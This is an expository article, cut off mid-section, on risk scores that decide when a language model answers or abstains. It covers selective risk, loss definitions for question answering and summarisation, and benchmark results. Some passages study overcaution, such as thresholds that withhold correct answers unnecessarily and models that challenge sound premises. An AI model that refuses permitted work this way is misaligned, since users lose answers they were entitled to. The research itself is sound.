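# Risk scores for deciding when a language model should answer or abstain

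## What a risk score measures and how it decides between answering and abstaining

A language model will produce some text for almost any request, even one it can't handle correctly. An operator who cannot accept that can let the system abstain, which means withholding all or part of an output. The system may reply "I don't know", refuse, or pass the case to a person. To abstain selectively, it needs a risk score, which is a number that estimates how bad an output is before anyone has checked it. The idea predates language models by about sixty years. Chow (1957) developed it for machines that read characters on cheques and similar documents and could reject a character instead of guessing.

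Which outputs count as bad depends on the task. A bad output is a wrong answer in question answering, a claim the source does not support in summarisation, toxic or harmful text in safety screening, and invented content in long-context generation. The same method works for all four, provided someone has defined exactly what the score is meant to estimate.

### Three quantities called risk

Papers on this topic use the word "risk" for three different quantities, which causes much of the confusion in the literature. Suppose a chatbot answers a question about a drug dose. The first quantity is the answer's loss, which is assigned after a pharmacist checks the answer and is usually 0 if the answer is fine and 1 if it is as bad as the definition allows. The second is the risk score, an estimate of that loss made before the check, and it is the only one of the three that exists when the system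 decides whether to answer or abstain. The third is the average loss over many such answers, for example a month's worth, which is what statisticians mean by risk.

Published papers do not keep to these distinctions. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) uses "task-specific risk" to mean the loss of a single output. In *SafeRBench* (2025), a safety benchmark, a judging model gives a finished answer a "risk score" from 0 to 3 for potential harm. This score is a graded loss because it is assigned after the answer is written.

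The "Risk-Sensitive Hallucination Score" in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a medical example, measures wording despite its name. It counts phrases such as treatment directives and urgency cues, weighted by severity, so a correct instruction to change a dose raises the score, while a false statement in neutral wording may not. Using the score as a threshold would therefore withhold outputs because of their wording. The paper warns that the score does not assess medical correctness and is not meant as a deployment threshold.

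### The rule, and the cost argument behind it

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) states the decision rule in its usual form. The system computes a score s(x) for the request x, answers if s(x) is at or below a threshold τ, and abstains otherwise. In many other papers, the system uses a confidence score instead and answers when it is at or above the threshold. Reversing the signs of the score and threshold turns one rule into the other, but the direction is worth checking in each paper.

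A typical score comes from Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*. They sample several responses to the same question, ask the model which of them agree, and count how many others match the candidate response. If few match, confidence is low and the system abstains. They acknowledge that the method cannot catch a wrong answer when the model is completely confident in it.

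A threshold is the right kind of rule because it minimizes expected loss. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer 0 and an abstention c. If the output has probability p of being wrong, answering has an expected loss of p, while abstaining always has a loss of c. The system should therefore answer when p is below c and abstain when p is above it. When p equals c, the two choices are equally good. For example, if passing a question to a clerk is a fifth as bad as a wrong answer, the system should answer whenever the chance of error is under 20%. If abstaining is as bad as a wrong answer, the system never has a reason to abstain.

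This is Chow's rule. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) added a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate of the best possible system. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the modern statement, which also covers graded losses. In this version, the expected loss for the input replaces p, and the system abstains when that loss exceeds the penalty for abstaining.

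The cost c is hard to set. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, ask the reader to imagine setting the costs for disengaging a car's autopilot, which few people could do. An operator can avoid setting c by fixing a target level for the risk and answering as many requests as possible within it, or by fixing the share of requests to answer and minimizing the risk. Franc and colleagues proved that all three formulations lead to the same kind of optimal rule and differ only in the threshold it uses. The rule is to answer when the expected loss is below the threshold and abstain when it is above, choosing at random in borderline cases where needed.

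The threshold can be higher than the target error rate, because the target applies to the average across all answered requests. Suppose the target is 10%, and half of all requests carry a 2% chance of error while the other half carry an 18% chance. Answering everything gives an average error rate of exactly 10%, so the operator can set the threshold at 0.18 and still meet the target. A threshold of 0.10 would withhold half the outputs unnecessarily.

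The requirements on the score depend on which formulation the operator picks. Chow's rule compares the score with a cost, so the score has to be a real probability or expected loss. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for the different classes. With a target risk or a target coverage, the operator can use labelled examples to set the threshold, so the score only has to rank outputs correctly. Geifman and El-Yaniv make this point about the output values of neural networks, which look like probabilities and are often poor ones, but may still rank outputs well.

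Another approach trains the model to say "I don't know" instead of using an explicit score. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches at equal rates of answering, over three models and three sets of factual questions. Of the questions that a model trained to abstain declined, the original model had got 84.3% wrong. For a threshold on semantic entropy, a score that measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, the figure was 84.6%. The trained model made fewer errors overall, but mainly because training had improved its answers. Its rate of answering was also fixed, whereas a threshold can be adjusted, which is a strong argument for keeping the score outside the model when there is a stated target to meet.

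### Coverage, selective risk and marginal risk

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, supplied the definitions that most later work uses, and they named the risk-coverage trade-off. Geifman and El-Yaniv carried both over to deep neural networks. For n requests, let aᵢ be 1 if the system answers request i and 0 if it abstains, and let Lᵢ be the loss of the output it produced, released or not. Then:

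coverage = (a₁ + … + aₙ) / n

selective risk = (a₁L₁ + … + aₙLₙ) / (a₁ + … + aₙ)

marginal risk = (a₁L₁ + … + aₙLₙ) / n

base risk = (L₁ + … + Lₙ) / n

Coverage is the share of requests that the system answers. Selective risk is the average loss over answered requests, and it is undefined if the system answers none. Marginal risk is the average loss over all requests, with each abstention counted as zero loss, so it equals coverage times selective risk. Base risk is the average loss if the system answered every request.

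For example, a model produces ten outputs, ranked from lowest to highest risk score, and the outputs at ranks 5, 8 and 10 are wrong. A threshold between the sixth and seventh scores releases six answers, one of them wrong. Coverage is then 60%, selective risk is 1/6 and marginal risk is 1/10. Releasing only the first four answers gives no errors.

| Outputs answered | Coverage | Wrong answers released | Selective risk | Marginal risk |
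|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 6 | 60% | 1 | 16.7% | 10% |
| 7 | 70% | 1 | 14.3% | 10% |
| 8 | 80% | 2 | 25% | 20% |
| 9 | 90% | 2 | 22.2% | 20% |
| 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% | 30% |

Marginal risk never falls as the threshold rises, because answering more questions cannot reduce the total loss. Selective risk can fall, as it does between five answers and seven, because the two added answers are correct and the one error is averaged over more answers. This difference affects the statistical guarantees that an operator can attach to a threshold.

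The choice between selective and marginal risk also changes how many answers the system withholds. If the operator wants risk of at most 20%, the system can release seven answers under selective risk and nine under marginal risk, but with nine, 22% of the answers users see are wrong. Both readings of the target are legitimate. Selective risk is the error rate for a person relying on released answers, while marginal risk gives the operator the share of all requests that end in a wrong answer.

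Minimizing the total penalty for wrong answers and abstentions gives other stopping points on the same ten outputs. If an abstention counts as 0.2 of a wrong answer, answering four outputs gives the lowest total penalty, 1.2. If it counts as 0.4, answering seven is best.

Marginal risk can mislead when reported alone because withholding more answers lowers it, even if they are withheld at random. As Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues note, a system that always abstains has a marginal risk of zero. In a less extreme example from Zhang and colleagues, one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Their marginal risks are 0.05% and 8%, but the second model might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

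*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 got 41.0% of short-answer questions wrong when it answered all of them. A procedure that first questions the model and blocks some requests reduced coverage to 85.0% and cut wrong answers by more than a quarter, to 29.7% of all questions. Part of that drop came from answering fewer questions, since withholding 15% of answers at random would have reduced the figure to about 35%. Among the questions the model did answer, the error rate fell from 41.0% to 34.9%, a considerably smaller improvement.

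Papers use these terms differently, so a reader comparing two reported percentages should first check the denominator of each. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use "risk" for marginal risk, while El-Yaniv and Wiener use it for selective risk. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "marginal" for the ratio of expected accepted errors to expected acceptance, which is selective risk as defined above.

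### How much a system must withhold

If the base risk exceeds the target for selective risk, Kotte shows that the system must withhold at least (base risk − target) / (1 − target) of its outputs when losses run from 0 to 1. This follows because the average loss is at most the target for released outputs and at most 1 for withheld ones, while the average over all outputs equals the base risk. For the ten outputs above and a target of 10%, the minimum is 0.2/0.9, or 22%, so the system must withhold at least three. In Kotte's tests on extracting names from news text, a model with 72 billion parameters had a base risk of 24% and so had to abstain on at least 15.6% of inputs to reach 10%. A model with 3 billion parameters had a base risk of 42% and had to abstain on at least 35.6%.

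The minimum abstention rate assumes a perfect ranking. In the ten-output example, the system has to withhold six outputs to get the error rate below 10%, twice the minimum, because the error at rank 5 is ranked above three correct answers. Changing the threshold can't fix the ranking. *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2026) reports the same effect with real programs. To meet a target of 20%, the system had to refuse over 80% of tasks when it used a score based on perplexity (how improbable the model finds its own text), but 30% when it used the paper's own score. Geifman and El-Yaniv found the same effect in image recognition, where the error rate at 60% coverage was 10% with one score and more than 20% with another.

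### What the definition of loss has to settle

All these formulas take the loss as given, but defining it involves the hard decisions, including why the system should abstain. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention in language models by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), distinguishes three grounds. The query may be unanswerable because it is ambiguous, lacks context or asks for something nobody could know. The model may lack the knowledge to answer reliably. Or an answer may conflict with human values such as safety or privacy. In the survey's scheme, each ground gets its own value between 0 and 1, and the system abstains fully if any value is 0. For values in between, the designer has to choose a function to combine them.

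One ground for abstaining can apply when another does not. Instructions for making a poison can be accurate, for example, so a system that scored only correctness would release them. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) looks at answerability and correctness and finds that neither score is enough on its own. It proposes setting a threshold for each and answering only when the output passes both, but leaves open whether a single combined score could work.

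The unit that the loss applies to can be an answer, a sentence, a claim (a single statement that can be checked on its own), a whole text or a set of answers. *SAFER* (2025) samples several candidates per question, and its risk level limits how often the set may contain no correct answer. A user who sees only one answer from the set needs a different guarantee.

For anything longer than a sentence, the designer must also define how the units combine into one loss. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), responses on two long-form test sets contained about 50 and 61 claims on average. Suppose each of 50 claims independently has a 2% chance of being false. If the loss is the share of false claims, the expected loss is 2%. If a single false claim makes the whole response count as wrong, the expected loss is 64%. An operator with a 5% target would release everything under the first definition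 and almost nothing under the second, even though the model makes the same errors.

Choosing a yes-or-no or graded loss has a similar effect on single outputs. Kotte scores name extraction by 1 − F1, where F1 combines the share of extracted names that are correct with the share of true names that the model found. A model that finds three of four names and adds no false ones gets a loss of 0.14. Under a yes-or-no loss that requires the complete list, it would get 1. Graded losses keep more information, but an average of 0.14 can come from many small omissions or a few total failures, which may call for very different responses.

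Calculating the loss also requires a standard for judging the answer, such as a reference answer, a source document or a written policy. Even a reference answer leaves room for interpretation. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use the prompt "Tell me a European capital". London and Paris are equally good answers, so the comparison has to depend on whether two answers are equally correct rather than whether they mean the same thing.

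The label source, which makes this comparison, can be a program, a judging model or a human expert. For short trivia answers, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues counted how many words of the reference appeared in the response. For longer answers, they had a model rate similarity from 1 to 10 and counted responses above a cut-off as correct. The labels therefore depend on a second threshold, and errors at this step affect every risk figure computed from them.

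The last choice is what counts as abstaining. Wen and colleagues include flat refusals, cautious answers with a disclaimer, and replies that set out several views without preferring one. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* replaces doubtful claims with vaguer ones, for example giving the decade of a birth instead of the exact date. Such partial abstention keeps some of the output's value, but it makes assigning zero loss to abstention harder to justify, since a vaguer claim can still be false and an answer with a disclaimer can still give a wrong dose.

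A common starting point for each of the four tasks looks like this:

| Choice | Question answering | Summarisation | Safety screening | Long-context generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit judged | whole answer | sentence or claim | whole reply | claim |
| Judged against | reference answer | source document | written safety policy | supplied documents |
| Loss | yes or no | yes or no per claim | severity grade | yes or no per claim |
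| Combining units | none needed | any unsupported claim | worst harm category | share of invented claims |
| Label source | matching program | human annotator | human reviewer | judging model |
| Abstaining | "I don't know" | hand to an editor | refusal | remove the claim |

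## Question answering: when an answer counts as wrong

Short factual questions are the easiest of the four tasks to label, because someone can write down the right answer in advance and compare the model's response with it. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues call the comparison rule a match function, m, which equals 1 if the response matches the reference answer for the question asked and 0 otherwise. A released answer has a loss of 1 − m. Researchers use very different rules for m, and these rules label ordinary answers differently.

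Suppose a user asks a model, "Which two elements did Marie and Pierre Curie discover in 1898?", and the reference answer is "polonium and radium". The model responds, "The Curies discovered radium in 1898 while they were studying uranium ore." The response is true, but it omits polonium and is longer than necessary.

### Comparing words

Exact match is the strictest rule. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) implements it by removing surrounding spaces, converting everything to lower case and checking whether the response is identical to one of the references. The Curie response fails this check, and so would a complete answer in a full sentence, such as "The Curies discovered polonium and radium in 1898 while they were studying uranium ore."

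Exact match rarely accepts a wrong answer but rejects many right ones. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026), a study of models that answer from retrieved documents, compared exact match with a judging model on 171,228 answers. The judge accepted every answer that passed exact match. It also accepted many that failed, and these made up 32.0% of all answers. If the judge is right, a system with a real error rate of 10% would have an error rate of 42% under exact match. By the formula for the minimum abstention rate, an operator with a 10% target would then have to withhold at least 36% of outputs, even though the system already meets the target.

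Word overlap gives partial credit. Precision is the share of the response's words that appear in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the response, and F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The Curie response has twelve words and the reference has three, with only "radium" in common. Precision is 1/12, recall is 1/3 and F1 is 0.13, so the loss is 0.87. The complete sentence has an F1 of 0.35, because eleven of its fourteen words are not in the reference. The one-word response "radium", which is only half the answer, has an F1 of 0.50. Researchers usually turn F1 into a yes-or-no label with a cut-off, but any cut-off that accepts the complete sentence also accepts the half answer.

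This sensitivity to length can outweigh real differences between systems. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on questions about long conversations and changed only the answer prompt. Average F1 was 18.7% with one prompt and 52.9% with another that asked for terse answers. An operator who based the loss on F1 could sharply reduce the measured risk by telling the model to be brief.

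Recall alone ignores the extra words. The complete Curie sentence gets full marks and the partial one gets 1/3, which is a better ordering, even though the missing "and" lowers the score as much as the missing "polonium". In the retrieval study, exact match and F1 fell as answers grew longer, while recall stayed close to the judge's verdicts. However, a response listing ten elements, including the right two, also gets full marks.

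Any similarity measure of this kind needs a cut-off before it can serve as a match function. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues choose theirs with conformal prediction, a family of methods that use labelled examples to set a threshold with a guaranteed limit on errors. This needs only a small set of hand-labelled pairs and is much better than picking a cut-off by eye.

### Comparing meanings

One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models*, count a response as correct if it entails the reference answer, which is first rewritten as a full sentence. A response can therefore add information to the reference but can't leave any out, so the complete Curie sentence is correct and the partial one is wrong.

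In practice, their labels are looser than this definition. They label responses automatically with a model trained to recognise entailment, scoring each response as one minus the probability that it contradicts the reference. The partial Curie response would score well because it doesn't contradict the reference. They also count as correct an answer that dates a film to 2008 when the reference gives 25 December 2008, although a year does not entail a date. Anyone who adopts an entailment label still has to decide whether an omission counts as an error.

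Lee and colleagues tested how much the label matters, using GPT-3.5 on questions that people had typed into a search engine. The system had to keep the error rate among its answers below 25%. They ran the procedure on 100 random splits of the data. With exact match as the label, it never found a threshold that it could certify, with high confidence, as meeting the target, but with human entailment labels it found one every time.

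The label also changed how many questions the system answered. When the score was agreement among sampled answers, the threshold chosen with exact match let the system answer 53% of questions, with a real error rate of 9%. The threshold chosen with a mixture of human and automatic entailment labels let it answer 78%, with an error rate of 18%. Both error rates were under the target, so the exact-match label made the system withhold answers to about a quarter of all questions unnecessarily.

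A judging model is now the more common choice. It receives the question, the reference and the response, and its instructions determine the loss:

- *SciEGQA* (2025), a dataset of questions about scientific documents, tells its judges to reject any response that leaves out required information. The partial Curie response has a loss of 1.
- *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses three grades for no, partial and exact alignment. It runs two prompts that present the reference and the response in different orders and averages the results. If both prompts return "partial", the loss is 0.5.
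- *ListQA* (2026), a test of questions whose answers are lists, grades each item separately and computes F1 over items. One right item out of two gives an F1 of 0.67 and a loss of 0.33.

These judges agree well with people, but not perfectly. *SciEGQA* reports agreement on 92.0% of 200 responses, and *ListQA* on 92.8% of 3,313 list items. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol graded answers from four frontier models, including its own, and matched the human grade on 90% to 93% of them. Roughly one label in twelve differs from a person's, which is a higher error rate than an operator with a 5% target would accept in the answers. Mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel in an average, but not when a threshold has to sort individual answers. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, the share of answers graded complete differed by only 1.4 percentage points between judge and humans.

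### Three grades instead of two

Many models say "I don't know" without an external threshold. Grading each response only as correct or incorrect treats such a reply the same as a false answer. Three-way grading separates the two by adding a "not attempted" label.

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) uses a grading prompt of this kind with worked examples. For a question asking the names of Barack Obama's children, the prompt classes "Malia" and "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" as incorrect, and "I don't know" as not attempted. By analogy, the partial Curie response is incorrect. If it had added that the model could not recall the other element, a grader might well have chosen "not attempted".

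An operator can calculate all the quantities they need from the three counts. If 50 of 100 responses are correct, 20 incorrect and 30 not attempted, coverage is 70%, selective risk is 20/70, or 29%, and marginal risk is 20%. Accuracy alone would not distinguish this model from one with 50 correct and 50 incorrect responses, because both score 50%. The three grades also let an operator set a separate penalty for wrong answers.

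The table gives the loss of the two full-sentence answers under each rule.

| Rule | Names radium only | Names both elements |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 | 1 |
| Word F1 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Word recall | 0.67 | 0 |
| Must entail the reference | 1 | 0 |
| Must not contradict the reference | 0 | 0 |
| Judge that rejects omissions | 1 | 0 |
| Judge with three levels of alignment | 0.5 | 0 |
| F1 over list items | 0.33 | 0 |
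| Correct, incorrect or not attempted | 1 (incorrect) | 0 |

Exact match and word F1 penalize the complete answer for its style, which makes them poor losses for any system that answers in sentences. The other rules give the same result for the complete answer but different results for the partial one because they treat omissions differently. How omissions should count depends on what the system is used for. A missing element may be harmless in a quiz but not in a list of dangerous drug interactions.

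### Scores that need no reference

When a user asks a new question, the system has no reference answer to compare with, so the risk score has to come from the model's own behaviour. Token probabilities take the least computation to obtain. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each. Multiplying these probabilities penalizes long answers: if every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of three tokens gets 0.73 and an answer of twelve gets 0.28. Most systems therefore average the negative logarithm of the probabilities over the tokens. This average requires no extra model runs, but it measures confidence in the wording as well as in the fact. A model that would always name radium may still spread its probability over several ways of phrasing the sentence.

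Agreement among samples avoids part of this problem because it compares whole answers. But comparing every pair among k samples takes on the order of k² extra calls to the model. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues describe a version that takes one call per sample. They ask the model how many of the other samples match each one, then average the possible counts, weighted by the probability the model gives each count.

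Semantic entropy also starts from several samples. A second model sorts them into clusters, putting two answers together if each entails the other. If pⱼ is the share of samples in cluster j, then:

semantic entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Ten samples with the same meaning give an entropy of 0. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.80 if seven samples share one meaning, two share another and one has a third, and 2.30 if all ten have different meanings. A high value indicates that the model would give a different answer if asked again.

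The last source is a probe, a small classifier whose input is the model's hidden state. The hidden state is the set of internal numbers that the model computes as it processes text. To train a probe, a developer collects questions, labels the model's answers as right or wrong, and fits the classifier to predict the label. The probe can run before the model starts writing, so a system can abstain without generating an answer. Any flaws in the correctness function that produced the labels also affect the probe.

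### Confident wrong answers

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a semantic entropy of 0, just as it would if the answer were right. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) measured how often this matters in four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions from each of three sets, one of general trivia and two of medical questions. They compared token probability, semantic entropy, a probe trained to predict correctness, and combinations of the probe with the other scores.

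Their main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The earlier example of ten ranked outputs, with errors at ranks 5, 8 and 10, has 21 pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answer has the higher score in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.81.

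On the trivia questions, the best score depended on the model:

| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |

Many of Qwen's answers, both right and wrong, had zero entropy. Adding the probe helped because it gave these answers a range of scores, often with higher risk for the wrong ones.

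A large cluster of answers with the same score creates what Phillips and colleagues call a risk floor. Suppose half of a model's answers have zero entropy and 10% of those are wrong. Even the strictest threshold that allows any answers lets the whole cluster through, so selective risk cannot fall below 10%. An operator with a 5% target would have to switch the system off or find another score. Phillips and colleagues observed this with Ministral on biomedical questions, where getting the error rate under 15% with the entropy-based scores meant withholding nearly every answer.

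AUROC does not reveal such a floor, since it averages over all pairs. Phillips and colleagues therefore also chose thresholds for target error rates from 5% to 30% and measured the average gap between the target and the actual error rate on new questions. For Gemma on trivia, the gap was 21.5 percentage points with semantic entropy and 5.7 with the combination. An operator who used semantic entropy with a target of 10% could have had an error rate of 30%.

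The evidence that adding the probe helps is weaker than the evidence for the problem it is meant to fix. Phillips and colleagues conclude that it generally helps. Their detailed results support this for token probability, where the combination had the higher AUROC in 10 of 12 model-dataset pairs, but against full semantic entropy it was higher in only 5. For Qwen on biomedical questions, adding the probe increased the gap between target and result from 19.7 to 38.9 points. Each test set held only 150 questions, so small differences mean little, and none of the models was near the frontier. Before relying on entropy, a developer should check how many of their own model's wrong answers have near-zero entropy, and add a probe if there are many.

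### Questions that nobody should answer

Some questions have no right answer. For example, "In which year did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize?" rests on a false premise, because she won only two. Any year is wrong, so the best response is to abstain or correct the premise. A risk score that estimates whether an answer is right should in principle be high for any answer to such a question.

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* shows that confidence scores mostly miss them. The paper tests five models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 14 billion parameters. It mainly uses SelfAware, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions, with up to 150 of each per model. It sorts the questions into three groups: answerable and answered correctly, answerable and answered wrongly, and unanswerable. The models got only 28% to 42% of the answerable questions right.

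The paper trains simple classifiers, called readouts, on two kinds of input from each model. The output readout uses the average log-probability of the answer's tokens and the model's uncertainty about the first token. The hidden readout uses the model's internal state at the end of the question. To make the comparison fair, the paper uses the same method to train each readout once to separate right answers from wrong ones and once to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. It repeats the answerability test on CREPE, a set of real questions from Reddit, some of which rest on false premises. The table shows the range of AUROC across the five models.

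| Input | Right or wrong (SelfAware) | Answerable or not (SelfAware) | Sound or false premise (CREPE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Hidden state | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |
| Words of the question only | not tested | 0.87 | 0.59 |

Output confidence partly tracks whether an answer is right but barely tracks whether the question has one. On the smallest model, average confidence in standardized units was 0.77 for right answers, −0.23 for wrong ones and −0.05 for answers to unanswerable questions. A threshold that blocks the last group would also block the wrong answers and many right ones. The answerability readout averaged 0.90, 0.86 and −0.90 for the same groups, so it cleanly separated unanswerable questions from answerable ones but could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

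Much of the hidden readout's success on SelfAware may come from recognising a style of question, so its scores of 0.97 to 0.99 are not proof that the models internally represent which questions have answers. SelfAware took its answerable and unanswerable questions from different sources, and a classifier that uses only the words in a question, without any language model, reaches 0.87 (last row of the table).

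CREPE is the better test because its questions with false premises and its sound ones come from the same forum and similar dates. Word choice predicts little there, and the hidden readout falls to 0.69–0.73. A simpler readout, which uses the difference between the average hidden states of the two groups, does slightly better at 0.74–0.78, so the signal is real but moderate. Output confidence performs close to chance because the models answer both kinds of question about as confidently.

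An alternative is to ask the model directly. On SelfAware, the question "Can you correctly answer the following question?" gave an AUROC of 0.88 for the Gemma model and 0.81 for Llama, but only 0.59 to 0.66 for the three Qwen models. On CREPE, asking whether a question rested on a false premise gave at most 0.67, and one model did worse than chance. The paper did not test semantic entropy, so it does not show whether sampled answers to these questions would disagree more.

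The weakness of direct questioning affects what the system does. In a trial on 240 CREPE questions, the Llama model was instructed to point out false assumptions instead of answering. It challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound ones. When the system gave this instruction only for questions that the hidden readout flagged, the model challenged 42% of false premises and 14% of sound ones. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, the share of challenges aimed at a false premise rose from 56% to 75%, a useful gain but smaller than the rough tripling of precision that the paper describes.

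### One threshold or two

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* requires an output to pass a threshold on both confidence and answerability, and sets a separate limit on each type of error. The system may answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and at most 50% of the answerable questions that the model gets wrong. Each limit is a share of one group of questions the system should abstain on, rather than of all the questions it answers, so neither is a selective risk.

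The paper chooses the thresholds on one part of the data and checks them on a second part. It uses the errors in the second part to calculate an upper limit that the real error rate is unlikely to exceed, and certifies a policy if both limits are within budget. It uses a third part to measure how many of the model's right answers the system still releases.

For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the two thresholds met both budgets and kept 75% of the right answers. A single confidence threshold also met both budgets but kept only 31%, because it had to be very strict to block the unanswerable questions. A learned fusion, which combines the signals into one score and applies a single threshold to it, kept 81%.

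These results are based on very few questions. Of the 16 right answers in the test data, the two-threshold policy kept 12, the single-threshold policy kept 5, and fusion kept 13. When the whole procedure was repeated on 100 random splits, the two-threshold policy passed in 68 of them and kept 0.59 of the right answers on average, so the split used for the main results was favourable.

The two-threshold policy also passed on the 14-billion-parameter model, keeping 0.47 of the right answers, but it failed on the three remaining models. The paper's results show that a threshold on answerability alone also passed on the 14-billion-parameter model, keeping 0.35, which contradicts the abstract's claim that only the two-threshold policy passed there.

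The 50% budget for wrong answers is also very loose. Llama answers 42 of every 100 answerable questions correctly and 58 wrongly. A policy that keeps 0.75 of the right answers releases about 32 of them, while the budget allows up to 29 wrong ones. On the data used for checking, the system released only 3 of 18 wrong answers, but with so few examples the upper limit on that share was still 38%. The two-threshold policy did not pass with a budget of 20% or 30% on any of the five models. The data used for checking held only 18 to 23 wrong answers per model, so the method needs far more labelled questions before it can support a strict target.

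Fusion is the simpler choice if the operator only wants to release as many right answers as possible. Two thresholds are better if the operator has to report the two error rates separately, or if one error is worse than the other. A medical service might accept an occasional wrong answer to a sound question but not a confident reply to a question that leaves out the patient's weight.

### How often models abstain unprompted

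Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested whether models abstain on such questions without any external threshold. They combined 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions and ran 20 models on them. The questions cover six situations:

- nobody knows the answer
- the premise is false
- the answer has changed since the model's training
- the answer depends on personal opinion
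- the context lacks a necessary fact
- the user's intention is unclear

One unanswerable question asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. For some datasets, the researchers made such questions by deleting the background information from ordinary mathematics and science problems.

The main measure is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. It ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on a medical set with missing context. Larger Llama models did hardly better than small ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even on mathematics and science. They often invented the missing information, and sometimes gave a definite final answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning.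 A system prompt describing when to abstain improved recall. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current models abstain.

Kirichenko et al. and Wen et al. both define abstention broadly, counting caveats and partial answers as well as "I don't know". The judging model that supplies the labels was right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample. In *Over-Searching*, a judge and a human agreed on 84% of abstention labels, and in 10 of the 16 disagreements the judge labelled the response an abstention but the human considered it an answer. Such mistakes make a system look safer than it is, because an answer labelled as an abstention gets a loss of zero even if it is wrong.

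## Summarisation: when a summary is inconsistent with its source

Unlike a question-answering system, a summarisation system can always compare a new output with a source document, the same text that a human reviewer would use. The risk score and the loss both come from this comparison and differ mainly in how carefully it is made.

### Supported, contradicted and added sentences

A summary sentence is factually inconsistent if the source does not support it. Researchers also call such a sentence unfaithful or, more loosely, a hallucination. Whether the sentence is true is a separate matter, as this invented news item shows:

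> The Eiffel Tower, which opened in 1899, will close on Monday so that engineers can repair two lifts. The work should take three days. Anyone with a ticket for those days will get a refund.

Suppose a model summarises it like this:

> The Eiffel Tower, which opened in 1899, will close on Monday. The tower is in Paris. Engineers will spend three weeks repairing two lifts.

The first sentence is consistent with the news item but false, because the tower opened in 1889 and the item has the date wrong. If the model had corrected the date, the sentence would have been true but inconsistent. The second sentence is true, but nothing in the item supports it. The third contradicts the item, which gives three days. A consistency score therefore does not detect errors in the source, and an operator who needs true summaries has to check the sources too.

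Most definitions count both additions and contradictions as inconsistent, but they differ on how much outside knowledge to allow. *BLooP* (2026), which tests a summarisation method, instructs annotators to avoid general knowledge and consider only the document. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) lets evaluators use credible outside references for widely accepted knowledge that the source presupposes. The sentence about Paris is inconsistent under the first rule but not the second. The looser rule suits a news digest, where background helps the reader. The stricter rule is safer for a patient's record, because a detail that is true of most patients may be wrong for this one.

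The standard can also vary within one field. For *CARE*, a safety layer for medical summaries, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) wrote judging instructions for each type of document. Clinical interpretation counts as supported in a summary of a doctor's conversation with a patient, but a diagnosis that the findings do not state counts as unsupported in a radiology summary.

Labelling additions and contradictions separately is useful even if both get a loss of 1, because they need different checks. A score that only detects contradictions, like the automatic labels that Lee and colleagues used for question answering, would pass the sentence about Paris. It would also pass an invented sentence about a rise in ticket prices, since the item doesn't mention prices.

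### Computing a support score

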